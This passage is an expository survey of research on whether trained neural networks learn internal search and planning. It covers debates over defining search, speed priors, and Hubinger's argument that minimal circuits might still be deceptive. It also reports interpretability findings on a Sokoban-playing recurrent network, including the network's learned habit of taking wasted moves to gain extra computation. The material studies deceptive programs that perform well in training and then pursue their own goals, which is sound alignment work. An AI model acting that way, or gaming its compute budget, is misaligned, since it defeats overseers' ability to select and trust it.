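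In the first experiment, ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random graphs with 20 points were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, they got almost none completely right, although no path in those graphs has more than 9 links. The networks had learned to rely on a heuristic, counting each point's links instead of following paths. This works well on random graphs because points with many links are usually connected to each other.

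Ye and colleagues traced this to training graphs whose paths were too long for the network to follow. On those graphs, the network gets wrong answers by following links but often gets right ones by counting them, so gradient descent strengthens the counting heuristic. When they trained only on graphs within the network's capacity, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the general procedure.

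This supports Vendrov in one respect, since training produced a heuristic when the budget was too small for the task. But the same small networks learned a general procedure when the problems fitted their budget. The experiment also didn't test partial searches, which can improve a chess move even though no real machine can search the whole game. The general procedure is a search only in a loose sense, because it follows links without scoring options and choosing the best.

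### Ways around the depth limit

Vendrov's limit of about 50 sequential steps applies to a single pass. A language model that writes out its reasoning gets another pass for each word or part of a word, and can use what it has already written. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that some kinds of transformer can solve every polynomial-time problem if they are allowed to write polynomially many intermediate steps. But training may not find a solution that a transformer can represent. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* cites a 2026 proof by Kraus and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, any function such transformers can learn in a way that generalizes to longer inputs is still in TC⁰.

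Models rely heavily on these written steps. He et al. tested open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. Erasing the written reasoning before the model gave its answer lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points.

The important quantity for a designer who wants to limit hidden search is how much a network can compute in sequence without writing anything readable. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed measuring this by the length of the longest computation with no interpretable intermediate step. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, applied a version of this measure to models with public weights. The measured depth mostly followed the number of layers and had grown slowly over recent years, so ordinary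 transformers still face the kind of limit Vendrov described.

Other designs can avoid this limit. DiffusionGemma, a language model, revises its text over repeated rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its serial depth at up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if what passes between rounds is unreadable. If people can read it, the ratio falls to 1.1.

### Where Vendrov expected exceptions

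Vendrov thought that gradient descent might still select for search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as solving randomly generated mazes. No rule of thumb finds the way through a random maze, so a program loses little performance by searching instead. Even a weak preference for simple programs could then be enough to favour search. The game built on the scrambling function SHA-256 has even fewer regularities to exploit.

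Chess has far more regularities than a maze. Masters remember positions from real games much better than novices do, because they see familiar groups of pieces as single units. *Searching for Search* notes that this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Positions in real games are therefore much more predictable than their number suggests, and heuristics can use that predictability. But many positions still depend on an exact sequence of captures, and in those positions chess is more like a maze.

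Vendrov attributed the example of human evolution to the pressure on genomes to be short, which Hubinger and colleagues had also noted. He added that future training methods might create a similar pressure, for example if training were spread over many computers with slow connections.

One reader thought this gave the genome too much credit, because people seem to owe much of their success to search, and asked what an equally capable algorithm without search would look like. Vendrov answered that humans outdid other species mainly by using language and imitation to accumulate knowledge, rather than by being especially good at thinking. The reader accepted that culture mattered but said people can invent a steam engine without generations of trial and error. The genome can explain why evolution favoured compact designs, but it doesn't show that a less compact design could do the same things.

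Vendrov offered AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, as a possible example. He thought it very unlikely that AlphaStar evaluates many possibilities before it acts. He was less sure about AlphaZero, a program for chess and other board games, when its neural network plays without the hand-written search. The reader considered that network perhaps the clearest case of search in any current system. By then, both suspected that they were using the word "search" differently.

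### What counts as search

Vendrov defines search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, and considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. Wentworth's definition depends instead on how many kinds of problem a process can solve, so the two definitions classify some processes differently.

| Process | Compares many candidates | Accepts many kinds of problem |
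|---|---|---|
| A thermostat | no | no |
| Exhaustive search for a winning chess move | yes | no |
| A person planning errands | only a few | yes |
| A standard route-finding algorithm | yes | yes, within route-finding |

Vendrov said that a person solving a problem might directly consider a few dozen possibilities and rely mostly on abstractions and analogies. He called this "not very search-like", but Wentworth considered it an advanced form of search. Vendrov and Sourbut objected that Wentworth's definition would also cover methods that calculate an answer directly, and another reader thought it would cover lookup tables. Wentworth replied that he excluded methods that work only for a small number of problems.

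Much of the apparent conflict between Vendrov and Wentworth comes from their different definitions of search. Both thought it wasteful to list and score complete plans, so Wentworth could accept most of Vendrov's argument about the resources search uses and still expect general problem-solving. One reader told Vendrov that if he meant only this narrow kind of search, its absence would matter little for safety. Vendrov answered that he meant something in between, a system that behaves as if it were comparing candidates, especially in situations unlike its training.

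Vendrov's argument should reassure the designer mainly about programs that compare many candidates. A general problem-solver that compares very few could take on new tasks without meeting his definition of search.

Even a planner of Wentworth's kind may have to list options somewhere. Leon Lang, commenting on Wentworth's post, noted that a computer asked which shops are open at a certain time still has to go through its database. Wentworth agreed that listing options works for small subproblems and said most of the effort goes into reducing a large problem to small ones. The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether gradient descent can build the machinery for that reduction within the fixed budget.

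### Selection and control

A system can also pursue a goal without comparing candidates. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski divided optimizers into two groups. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each, and is judged only by its final choice. A control process acts once in each situation, and every action counts. A thermostat is a controller, and so is a heat-seeking missile that steers by formula, even if it contains a simple model of its target's movements. Vendrov limited his conclusion to selection, and thought that gradient descent might well produce control, including layered systems in which one controller sets targets for others.

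The groups overlap. A chess program is a controller in its game, because it can't take a move back, but it usually chooses each move by selection. Demski wrote that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. The search needs something like a controller to decide which option to examine next, since every evaluation uses computation. He also noted that selection turns into pure control as evaluations use more computation, until the system can only produce one option and try to make it good. A tight budget has the same effect, as in the first row of the chess table.

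A controller without internal search has one advantage for its designer, which is that faster hardware need not change its behaviour. A thermostat with a faster processor, for example, keeps the room at the same temperature. But a controller could still pursue the wrong goal. Demski thought such a system might be severely misaligned, though it wouldn't explicitly plan to betray its makers. Vendrov's intuition was that a search system is more likely than an equally capable controller to fail catastrophically in unfamiliar situations. He called the point unclear, and said either could be lethal if it were capable enough.

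Checking a trained network for search requires a definition that applies to its internal workings. *Searching for Search* explains why such a definition is hard to write. Few people would say that an image classifier searches, even though it narrows a vast number of possible images down to one label. But a real search may never represent a complete solution. For example, a chess player can look for threats that any good plan has to deal with, and a researcher who looked inside a network only for candidate moves could miss this kind of search.

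A sequel, *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), tried to write a definition that covered every case, including generating options at random and keeping the best, improving a single option step by step, and repeatedly discarding half of the possibilities. The essay calls the resulting definition too broad to be of any use for finding search in a network. Limited depth makes the problem worse, because a network with a fixed number of layers can only approximate a search that might run indefinitely, and it has to do so with a series of heuristics. Such an approximation may have no consistent objective, so finding it might not reveal what the network is optimizing for. The essay suggests looking for smaller parts with clearer definitions, such as a step that scores options or one that eliminates them.

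## Whether choosing the fastest or smallest program keeps search out

If the computation used for search could be better used for heuristics, a designer might try to keep search out by choosing the fastest or smallest program that plays well enough. Whether this works depends on what she selects for.

### Three ways to select for speed

In the chess designer's contest, a program may use up to ten seconds per move, and the program with the best score wins. She could instead set a target score and pick the program that reaches it with the least computation. Or she could penalize running time and weigh that penalty against something else, such as the program's length.

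These rules can choose different programs. Suppose there are only two candidates. One is a search that is 1,000 bits long, runs for 2^30 steps per move (about a billion) and scores 60 percent against a set of test opponents. The other is a 10,000-bit collection of heuristics that runs for 2^10 steps per move (about a thousand) and scores 55 percent. To penalize both length and running time, add one bit to a program's length for every doubling of its running time. The total is then 1,000 + 30 = 1,030 bits for the search and 10,000 + 10 = 10,010 bits for the heuristics.

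| Selection rule | Program chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Best score within 2^20 steps | heuristics | the search can't finish |
| Best score within 2^40 steps | search | 60 percent beats 55 |
| Fewest steps for a score of at least 50 percent | heuristics | 2^10 steps against 2^30 |
| Fewest steps for a score of at least 58 percent | search | the heuristics score too low |
| Lowest length plus one bit per doubling of time | search | 1,030 against 10,010 |

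The runtime penalty in the last row is very small, since running a million times longer adds only about 20 bits. The designer would have to raise it above 450 bits per doubling of runtime before the heuristics scored better than the search. A penalty proportional to the number of steps has a much larger effect. At one bit per million steps, the search totals about 2,074 bits and still wins, but at one bit per 100,000 steps it totals about 11,737 bits and loses.

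A hard time cap doesn't reward a program for finishing early. If the cap is ten seconds and a chess program can choose a decent move in one, any search that fits into the remaining nine and improves its score is worth adding. Most arguments about speed and search concern the fastest or smallest program that does a job, but the designer's contest selects the program that scores best within the cap.

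### Speed priors

The rule that adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time is an example of a speed prior. A prior gives each candidate a probability before any evidence comes in. A simplicity prior halves a program's probability for every extra bit of length, regardless of its running time. This speed prior also halves the probability each time the running time doubles.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior in 2002. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) describes a speed prior as a probability distribution that puts low probability on strings no program can compute efficiently. The paper proves that its version can predict a wide class of sequences, but computing it takes doubly exponential time, so nobody could train a chess program with it directly.

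A speed prior of this kind can still favour search. If a program needs one 30-bit answer, trying all 2^30 possibilities adds a 30-bit penalty for time, and storing the answer adds a 30-bit penalty for length. Storing has the lower total penalty because a search also needs instructions. But each further stored answer adds another 30 bits, while the search can reuse the same instructions. If those instructions take 1,000 bits, the search has the lower total penalty once the program needs 35 answers, and a chess program needs far more than that.

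Heuristics can also shorten a search instead of replacing it. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves that, for a search based on a distribution close to Schmidhuber's, the logarithm of the speed-up from past data equals the information that the data shares with the solution. Ten relevant bits therefore make the search about a thousand times faster. If one bit of program length counts as much as one doubling of run time, the penalty for storing those ten bits cancels out the time they save.

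### The 2019 conjecture about circuits

Hubinger and colleagues hypothesized that penalizing description length favours mesa-optimizers, while penalizing running time disfavours them. They saw search at run time as work that the base optimizer has delegated to the program. If running time is heavily penalized, the base optimizer does better to do that work in advance and store the results as heuristics. The worked example fits this hypothesis but shows that the effect can be weak. The time penalty counted against the search by 20 bits, but the search still won by almost 9,000 bits.

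They also offered a conjecture, which they called speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, each of which performs a simple operation such as "and", "or" or "not". It has no loops, so signals pass through it once. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. For example, checking whether eight switches are all on takes seven "and" gates. The depth is 7 if the gates form a chain, but only 3 if they are arranged like a knockout tournament.

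A program can contain one routine for scoring a move and call it a thousand times. A circuit has no loops, so to compare a thousand moves it needs something like a thousand copies of the routine. Search therefore takes many gates in a circuit, but stored answers need gates too. A table that gives a yes or no for each of the million or so possible 20-bit inputs can take about 20 million gates when built in the obvious way, yet it is fewer than 30 gates deep. Choosing the shallowest circuit therefore favours tables much more than choosing the smallest one does.

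*Training trace priors and speed priors* describes this tendency towards tables as a general problem with speed priors, which produce circuits that memorize the results of long calculations for every case in training. Such a circuit might contain no search, but a chess program built this way would have no good way to choose a move in a new position.

The game built on the scrambling function SHA-256 suggests that the conjecture is too strong, because trying out sequences of moves is the only known way to beat chance in it. A circuit that tries seven sequences and picks a winning one would succeed about 99 percent of the time, whereas a table of every possible starting string would be impossibly large. The smallest known circuits for this game therefore search with an explicit objective. This isn't a proof, because someone might still find a shortcut.

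### Christiano's question

The conjecture grew out of a narrower question that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* (2018), which was whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A daemon, in his sense, is a program that reasons about consequences and makes good predictions only because doing so serves its own goal. When circumstances change, its outputs may start to serve that goal at the user's expense.

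Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favours short programs and ignores running time. He attributed the problem to "too much compute" and suspected it would go away if one selected only for computational efficiency.

Christiano's intuition was that a smaller circuit could leave out superfluous reasoning. Suppose a circuit works out whether it should predict well, concludes that it should, and then makes its prediction. A circuit with the answer "yes" built in would be smaller and could never reach a different conclusion. Christiano also noted that some part of a daemon has to do the actual prediction. That part is itself a smaller circuit, so the rest should be unnecessary.

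This is hard to prove. The natural approach would be to give a procedure for removing the superfluous part of any daemon, but cryptographic methods can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could find that part. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof would have to establish this without showing how to build it. Christiano did not think the question was very important in itself, because almost all realistic training methods also strongly favor simple programs. He hoped that answering it would help with similar but more important problems.

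The intuition gives the chess designer a reason to expect the smallest circuit to leave out any reasoning about whether to play well. But comparing moves may be how the circuit plays well, and it is superfluous only if something smaller can choose equally good moves. The smallest chess circuit could therefore be free of daemons and still consist almost entirely of search.

### Hubinger's construction

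Hubinger took up Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). His concern was deceptive programs, which do well in training so that they are selected, then behave badly. He argued that a speed penalty can fail to rule them out, even though a deceptive program spends extra time checking whether training is over. His argument involves a circuit that runs its own learning algorithm.

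1. Take a set of tasks, such as sorting pictures into categories, in which each task comes with its own labelled examples. The circuit receives those examples as part of its input.
2. Assume that the smallest circuit that reaches a required average score on the whole set is a learner. It uses the examples to search for a good policy, and then runs that policy.
3. Assume that on at least one of the tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive.
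4. Merge the tasks into one big task. This begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random, and nothing the circuit does can move it from that task to another.
5. A circuit reaches the required score on the merged task exactly when it reaches the required average on the original set. The smallest circuit for the merged task is therefore the same learner, and it behaves deceptively whenever the draw produces the task from step 3.

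The last two steps are routine, and the conclusion depends on the two assumptions. One reader pointed out that the proof uses no facts about deception, so any other property could take its place. The proof requires the smallest circuit for the set to be deceptive on at least one task, but it doesn't require the circuit to search. The reader summarized Hubinger's result as showing that two open problems are equivalent, one about sets of tasks and one about single tasks. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general. He had described the search because it plausibly explained why the assumptions might hold.

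The construction gives no independent reason to expect small circuits to search, because step 2 assumes that a small circuit does. If the assumption is true, merging the tasks and selecting the smallest circuit will not remove the search.

### Would the smallest circuit really learn?

Another reader asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy when it could have the policy built in. People train image classifiers because they don't know how to write good ones, but the smallest circuit is chosen from all possible circuits, including those nobody would know how to write. If requiring the smallest circuit removes deception because deception is superfluous, it should also remove the search and keep only the result. With several tasks, the circuit could first identify the task and then use the policy stored for it.

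Hubinger had partly answered this in a footnote. He expected the smallest circuit to look like a lookup table at first, but a table grows with the number of tasks, while a learner can handle each new task with the same machinery. Suppose a learner takes a million gates and each built-in policy takes a thousand. The learner is then smaller than the set of built-in policies if there are more than 1,000 tasks.

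He also replied that the smallest circuit differs from the fastest program. A program can store an enormous table and read only the entry it needs, but a circuit's size includes every entry. The reader first argued that the two measures would be fairly similar, then withdrew the argument. The table is therefore a better objection to claims about the fastest program than to Hubinger's claim about the smallest circuit.

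Hubinger's example of a task too varied for a table was finding the lowest point of any convex, or bowl-shaped, function. There are infinitely many of these, and he would have been surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent. The reader accepted that no table could cover them all but still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics. That is clearly right for some convex functions. For example, the lowest point of ax² + bx + c, with a positive, is at −b/(2a), which takes a few operations and no search to calculate. Many other convex functions have no such formula. Whether the fastest solution uses search therefore depends on how much structure the task has, as in Vendrov's argument about gradient descent.

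Step 2 probably doesn't describe a program that plays only chess. The rules never change, so the program doesn't need to learn a new policy mid-game, and ten seconds might not be enough time to learn one. Searching for a move is more plausible, because building in answers for every position that could arise would take far too many gates. A program that had to play any board game from a description of its rules would fit Hubinger's assumption much better.

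### Why the guarantee may not be passed on

Even if someone proved that the fastest program for a task is always safe, a learner inside that program could still choose an unsafe policy, because finding the fastest policy usually takes longer than finding a slower one. For example, a learner might need 1,000 steps to find a policy that runs in 50 steps, but 100,000 steps to find one that runs in 10. For a single use, the totals are 1,050 and 100,010 steps, so the fastest program overall uses the slower policy. The longer search would save time only if the program used the policy more than 2,475 times. Otherwise, the program runs a policy that takes 40 more steps than the faster one, and those steps could contain the kind of superfluous reasoning that the designer wanted to remove.

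Hubinger called this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". He suggested that a fast learner would choose its policies at least partly for simplicity, which would bring back the pressure towards short programs, and therefore towards search, one level down. He left open whether some other objective could make the program choose its policies by the same rule the designer used to choose the program.

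A hard cap also limits the learner and the policy, because their steps count towards the program's total. Neither can use more than ten seconds on the designer's machine. But the cap limits only the amount of computation, and a faster machine weakens that limit.

### Speed priors after 2019

Most of the work on speed priors in 2022 was about deception, and some of it took internal search for granted. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (April 2022) compares three programs that all contain the same search routine:

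- An honest program stores something close to the training objective and searches for actions that achieve it.
- A simple deceptive program stores only a very simple goal of its own. In every episode, it works out again that it has to do well in training to pursue that goal later.
- A fast deceptive program checks whether training is over and chooses its goal accordingly.

The fast deceptive program is both slightly slower and slightly longer than the honest one, so it loses under any mixture of the two penalties. The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but slower, so that comparison depends on how length is weighted against time. The essay argues that storing a fact usually adds less to the total penalty than working it out again, because a search has to consider wrong answers along the way. This is doubtful if each doubling of running time counts as one bit of length.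 A program that already has a search routine can use it to work out the training objective with little extra length. Even if this doubles the running time, it adds one bit to the penalty, while storing a ten-bit fact adds ten. A stronger time penalty could favour the honest program instead, but that program would still search.

The essay also proposes training a network with a small number of repeated passes per action, then adding a few more only if it performs badly. This series of hard caps approximates the rule of choosing the program that reaches a required performance with the least computation. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a December 2022 review, says this kind of strategy is probably too expensive to be competitive. It also says that several types of program might become good enough at the same point, in which case the method would not separate them.

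Paul Colognese, in *Deception I ain't got time for that* (2022), also argued that training which favours programs that use less computation might help prevent deception. According to the review, he preferred penalizing average running time to penalizing the maximum. Suppose a chess program needs ten seconds for one position in a hundred and one second for each of the rest. If it spends nine more seconds on every easy position, its average rises from 1.09 seconds to 10, but its maximum stays the same. The designer's deadline works like a penalty on the maximum, so it allows unneeded computation in every easy position.

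Strong selection for speed may also hurt performance. Both the April essay and the review discuss double descent, a pattern in which a model's results on new data first improve as the model grows, then get worse, and then improve again. The worst point comes at about the size where the model can just fit its training data. If size is a reasonable measure of speed, choosing the fastest model that fits the data means choosing one of about that size. The review proposes penalizing depth instead, since networks with different widths and depths can perform equally well.

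The forwarding problem remained unsolved. The review describes attempts by James Lucassen, who studied a toy search that runs more and more programs in parallel, one step at a time. This model behaved too erratically to show which prior a search would pass on. He also considered circuits in the form of trees, where each gate's output goes to only one place. The parts of a tree share nothing, so the smallest tree must use the smallest version of each part. But a tree has to recompute any result it needs twice, and the review reports that trees were too limited for interesting problems.

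The review still presented the claim that the fastest program is not deceptive as a conjecture, and called forwarding the central obstacle. It warned that many of the arguments lacked formal proofs, and that results about circuits and idealized computers might not apply directly to neural networks.

### Finding small and fast programs in practice

Even if the smallest circuit were free of search, a designer might have no way to find it. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) cites a proof that deciding whether any circuit of a given size fits a set of labelled examples is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless a large class of difficult problems also has efficient solutions. The paper itself shows that, for circuits without "not" gates, even approximating the smallest size is hard under a standard assumption.

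A designer would therefore usually have to accept a circuit that is only fairly small, and Christiano's intuition gives much less assurance about those. If the smallest circuit has a billion gates, one that is 1 percent larger has 10 million extra gates, which could implement a search or reasoning about whether to cooperate.

Replacing a slow procedure with a faster one is more practical. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) studies a process in which a slow system learns a task and a faster system then learns it from the slow one. In one version, the slow system calls a model many times, adding to the text at each call, and the fast system produces the result in a single call. If each call adds one symbol and takes time proportional to the length of the text, 50 calls starting from 100 symbols take about 62 times as long as one call on the starting text.

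Hubinger and colleagues expected a time penalty to encourage this kind of advance computation. The grandmaster-level chess network from Ruoss and colleagues is similar, because Stockfish did its searching before the games began and added nothing to the network's running time.

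## Planning found in recurrent networks that play Sokoban

Researchers can test the arguments for and against internal search by looking inside trained networks. They have done this in great detail with a small recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid. The network's designers gave it a fixed amount of computation per move and no planner. It learned to plan anyway, although it is less clear whether its planning counts as search.

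### A game in which one push can be fatal

A standard level has four boxes and four targets in a playable area of eight by eight squares. The player moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square unless a wall or another box blocks its way. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner can't be moved again, and if that corner isn't a target, the level can't be solved.

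Some pushes look helpful but make the puzzle unsolvable. Suppose a dead-end corridor has a target at its entrance and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearest box onto the first target earns an immediate reward but blocks the player from entering the corridor. The player has to consider the far end before making the first push. Sokoban is also hard in theory. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that it is PSPACE-complete, meaning that on boards of unlimited size it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

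### Nine layers of computation per move

In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used a general architecture with no built-in planning method and relied on ordinary training to produce one. Their design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a stack of layers that each keep a memory laid out like the board. In the version that later researchers studied most, each layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number for every square. A layer updates a square mainly from the squares around it, so information about a route travels across the board a little at a time.

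Before each move, the network runs through its stack of layers a fixed number of times. The most-studied version has three layers and runs through them three times, so it applies nine layers in sequence. It then makes its move and carries its memory over to the next move.

The network was trained with rewards. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), it lost 0.1 points for every move, gained 1 for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing one off, and gained 10 for finishing the level. This kind of training is called "model-free" because the network has no separate component that predicts the board after a move. No hand-written code tries out moves for it either.

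Training always scored the network at three rounds per move, so it is a program selected under a fixed budget, although its memory loosens that limit.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC, with 1.29 million parameters, and compared it with a 3.07-million-parameter ResNet, which has no memory between moves. The table shows the percentage of levels each network solved. The "medium" levels are harder than the training levels because Guez and colleagues picked them from levels that a partly trained network couldn't solve.

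| Training steps | ResNet, ordinary levels | DRC, ordinary levels | ResNet, medium levels | DRC, medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8 | 95.4 | 18.6 | 47.9 |
| 500 million | 93.1 | 97.9 | 39.7 | 66.6 |
| 1 billion | 95.4 | 99.2 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| 2 billion | 97.9 | 99.3 | 59.4 | 76.6 |

The DRC's lead is much larger on the medium levels. This fits the idea that it plans, but a network with better heuristics could produce the same scores.

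### What extra thinking steps change

Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more levels when it had extra thinking steps at the start. In a thinking step, the experimenter shows the network the same board again and ignores the move it chooses. Each step adds three rounds of computation without changing the network's weights.

In the 2024 experiments, six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percent. Performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions.

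The extra steps mostly prevented hasty pushes. On levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early without them. On one of these levels, the network without extra steps moved the wrong box first and then cut another box off from its target. With six thinking steps, it placed the boxes in an order that left room for all of them. More thinking did not always help, though. It led to a slower solution on another level, and the network solved one larger level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more.

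Most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million of 2 billion training steps. It grew a little until about 200 million steps, then levelled off on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculated that the network was getting better at deciding for itself when to take more time, so giving it extra steps helped less.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained another DRC of the same size and tested it on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels with zero to five thinking steps. It solved more levels of both kinds with thinking steps than without them. They also trained two variants that each perform nine layer updates per move. With five thinking steps, the variant with nine layers and one round per move solved an additional 5.3 percent of medium levels, but the variant with one layer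 and nine rounds solved only an additional 0.8 percent. The benefit of extra thinking steps therefore depends on what a network has learned to do with them, as well as on how much computation it gets.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The network also learned to get more computation without the experimenters' help. At the start of some levels, it walks the player in a small circle back to the same square without touching a box. Each of these moves loses 0.1 points but gives the network three more rounds of computation. Finishing the level earns 10 points, so a few such moves can be worthwhile if they prevent a push that makes the level unsolvable.

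Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels, most of which began within the first five moves. They found several signs that the cycles serve to gain time:

- Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early cycles.
- When the experimenters replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels.
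- Some networks could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As standing still became cheaper, they did it more often, while the total number of wasted steps stayed about the same.

This bears on whether a time limit will restrict what a program can do, as one might hope. The designers fixed the computation per move, but the network could choose how many moves to take, so it could get more computation by taking extra moves. A chess program can't pass its turn, but one that carries its memory between moves could play a safe waiting move to do the same.

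### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained probes on the network's memory to find out what it uses its computing time for. One probe predicts, for each square, whether the player will step onto it again and from which direction. The other predicts whether the player will push a box off the square and which way the box will go. Each probe receives only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square and has 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to work out a plan itself. Similar probes given the board instead of the memory did much worse.

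The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, and often show a complete solution very early in a level. The plan maps where the boxes will go rather than listing moves, and it usually doesn't specify which route the player will follow first. Bush and colleagues tried to read out which move the network would make in a given number of steps, up to ten, but their probes did only moderately better than probes given only the board.

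The routes grow over successive rounds, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several can grow at once. Bush and colleagues compared this to bidirectional search, which works from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. This suits a network that can extend a route only a short distance at a time, because working from both ends roughly halves the time needed to connect the box and the target.

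The network also changes routes that would cause problems. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor to the nearest target, which would have cut the player off from another box. Within a few rounds, the arrows had moved to a longer route that left the corridor open. In another level, the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target. One box could reach only that target, and the network redirected the other.

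The link between planning and extra time is clearest in a set of levels built like the corridor example. To solve at least half of them, the network needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14. In the longest corridors, the probes showed a route growing backward from the far end. Once the route reached the entrance, the plan changed from pushing the nearby box onto the target to pushing it out of the way.

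Bush and colleagues also saved copies of the network during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose plans the probes could read best also gained the most from thinking steps.

### Changing the plan

A probe can detect information that a network stores but doesn't use. To check that the plan affects the network's moves, Bush and colleagues edited the plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and 200 with a short and a long path for a box. The network normally chose the short path. They then changed its memory to mark the squares on the short path as "never" and the start of the long path with an arrow along that path. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the level by the long path. As a comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

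| Layer edited | Player's path | Player's path, random edit | Box's path | Box's path, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits could also replace thinking time. On a set of 200 corridor levels, the network solved none without thinking steps. Adding an arrow that led the player into the corridor, or one that moved the nearby box aside, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

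These were simple levels built for the purpose. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that editing the planned direction of a box changed the network's next action as intended 49.3 percent of the time. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when they counted an edit as successful if any of the alternative directions worked. The network seemed to resist edits that would push a box into an obvious dead end. Edits to the player's planned direction had much less effect, succeeding 7.1 and 20.7 percent of the time on the same two measures. The network therefore appears to plan mainly where the boxes should go and then fit the player's movements to that plan.

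In October 2026, AI systems repeated much of this analysis. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether the network forms internal plans, but withheld the 2025 results and blocked web access. Du and Chung had divided the paper by Bush and colleagues into 11 findings, and the team recovered an average of 8.33 of them over three runs. It was best at identifying what information to probe for, struggled more with interventions, and missed the finding that the network plans from both ends. The replication is limited because Stephen Chung worked on both papers and the AI models may have seen the earlier one in training. However, other AI research systems built on some of the same models recovered less than 20 percent of the findings, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result.

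### How the network builds a route

Probes show what the plan is but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained much of that process in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by examining the network's weights. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels store parts of the plan directly, and called these path channels. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square and another box down across it later.

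The network builds a route in four steps, which overlap in time:

1. **Starting.** Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the player. They activate path channels on nearby squares, which creates short pieces of route leading away from the boxes and towards the targets.
2. **Extending.** Other weights copy each piece of route one square further in the same direction, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker weights copy it into a channel for a different direction, which makes a turn. Routes therefore tend to run straight until something stops them.
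3. **Pruning.** Obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels, which stop the route. The weights that extend routes also carry these negative numbers back along the blocked piece and erase it.
4. **Choosing.** Path channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square. The strongest one reinforces itself and switches off its rivals. This competition affects only the channels for the near future, so it doesn't erase plans for later.

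Further channels then work out how the player should move to carry out the box plan, and pass the next move to the output.

The steps worked together in one level on a 20-by-20 board. A route growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. It continued straight because the weights for that branch were stronger, but it later ran into a wall. Negative numbers spread back from the wall towards the junction and weakened the straight branch. The turning branch then grew until it met the piece of route coming from the box. When the experimenters made the numbers at the wall positive, the network kept the straight branch and planned a route through the wall.

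The researchers repeated this test on 512 levels, in places where a planned route was suddenly fading next to a negative number. Making the number positive stopped the fading in 85.1 percent of cases in the channels for later moves, but in only 48.9 percent in the channels for the near future, where negative numbers are also used in the competition between directions.

Other tests support the rest of the account. Erasing the path channels' state from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the difference wasn't due only to the number of channels. Editing the box channels changed the network's action as intended 86.3 percent of the time. On a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights that let directions suppress each other left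 both routes active.

The competition between directions formed after about 19 million training steps, less than 1 percent of the total. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of path channels and extension weights, and most showed clear suppression between directions. The method is therefore unlikely to be specific to one training run.

### Levels unlike those in training

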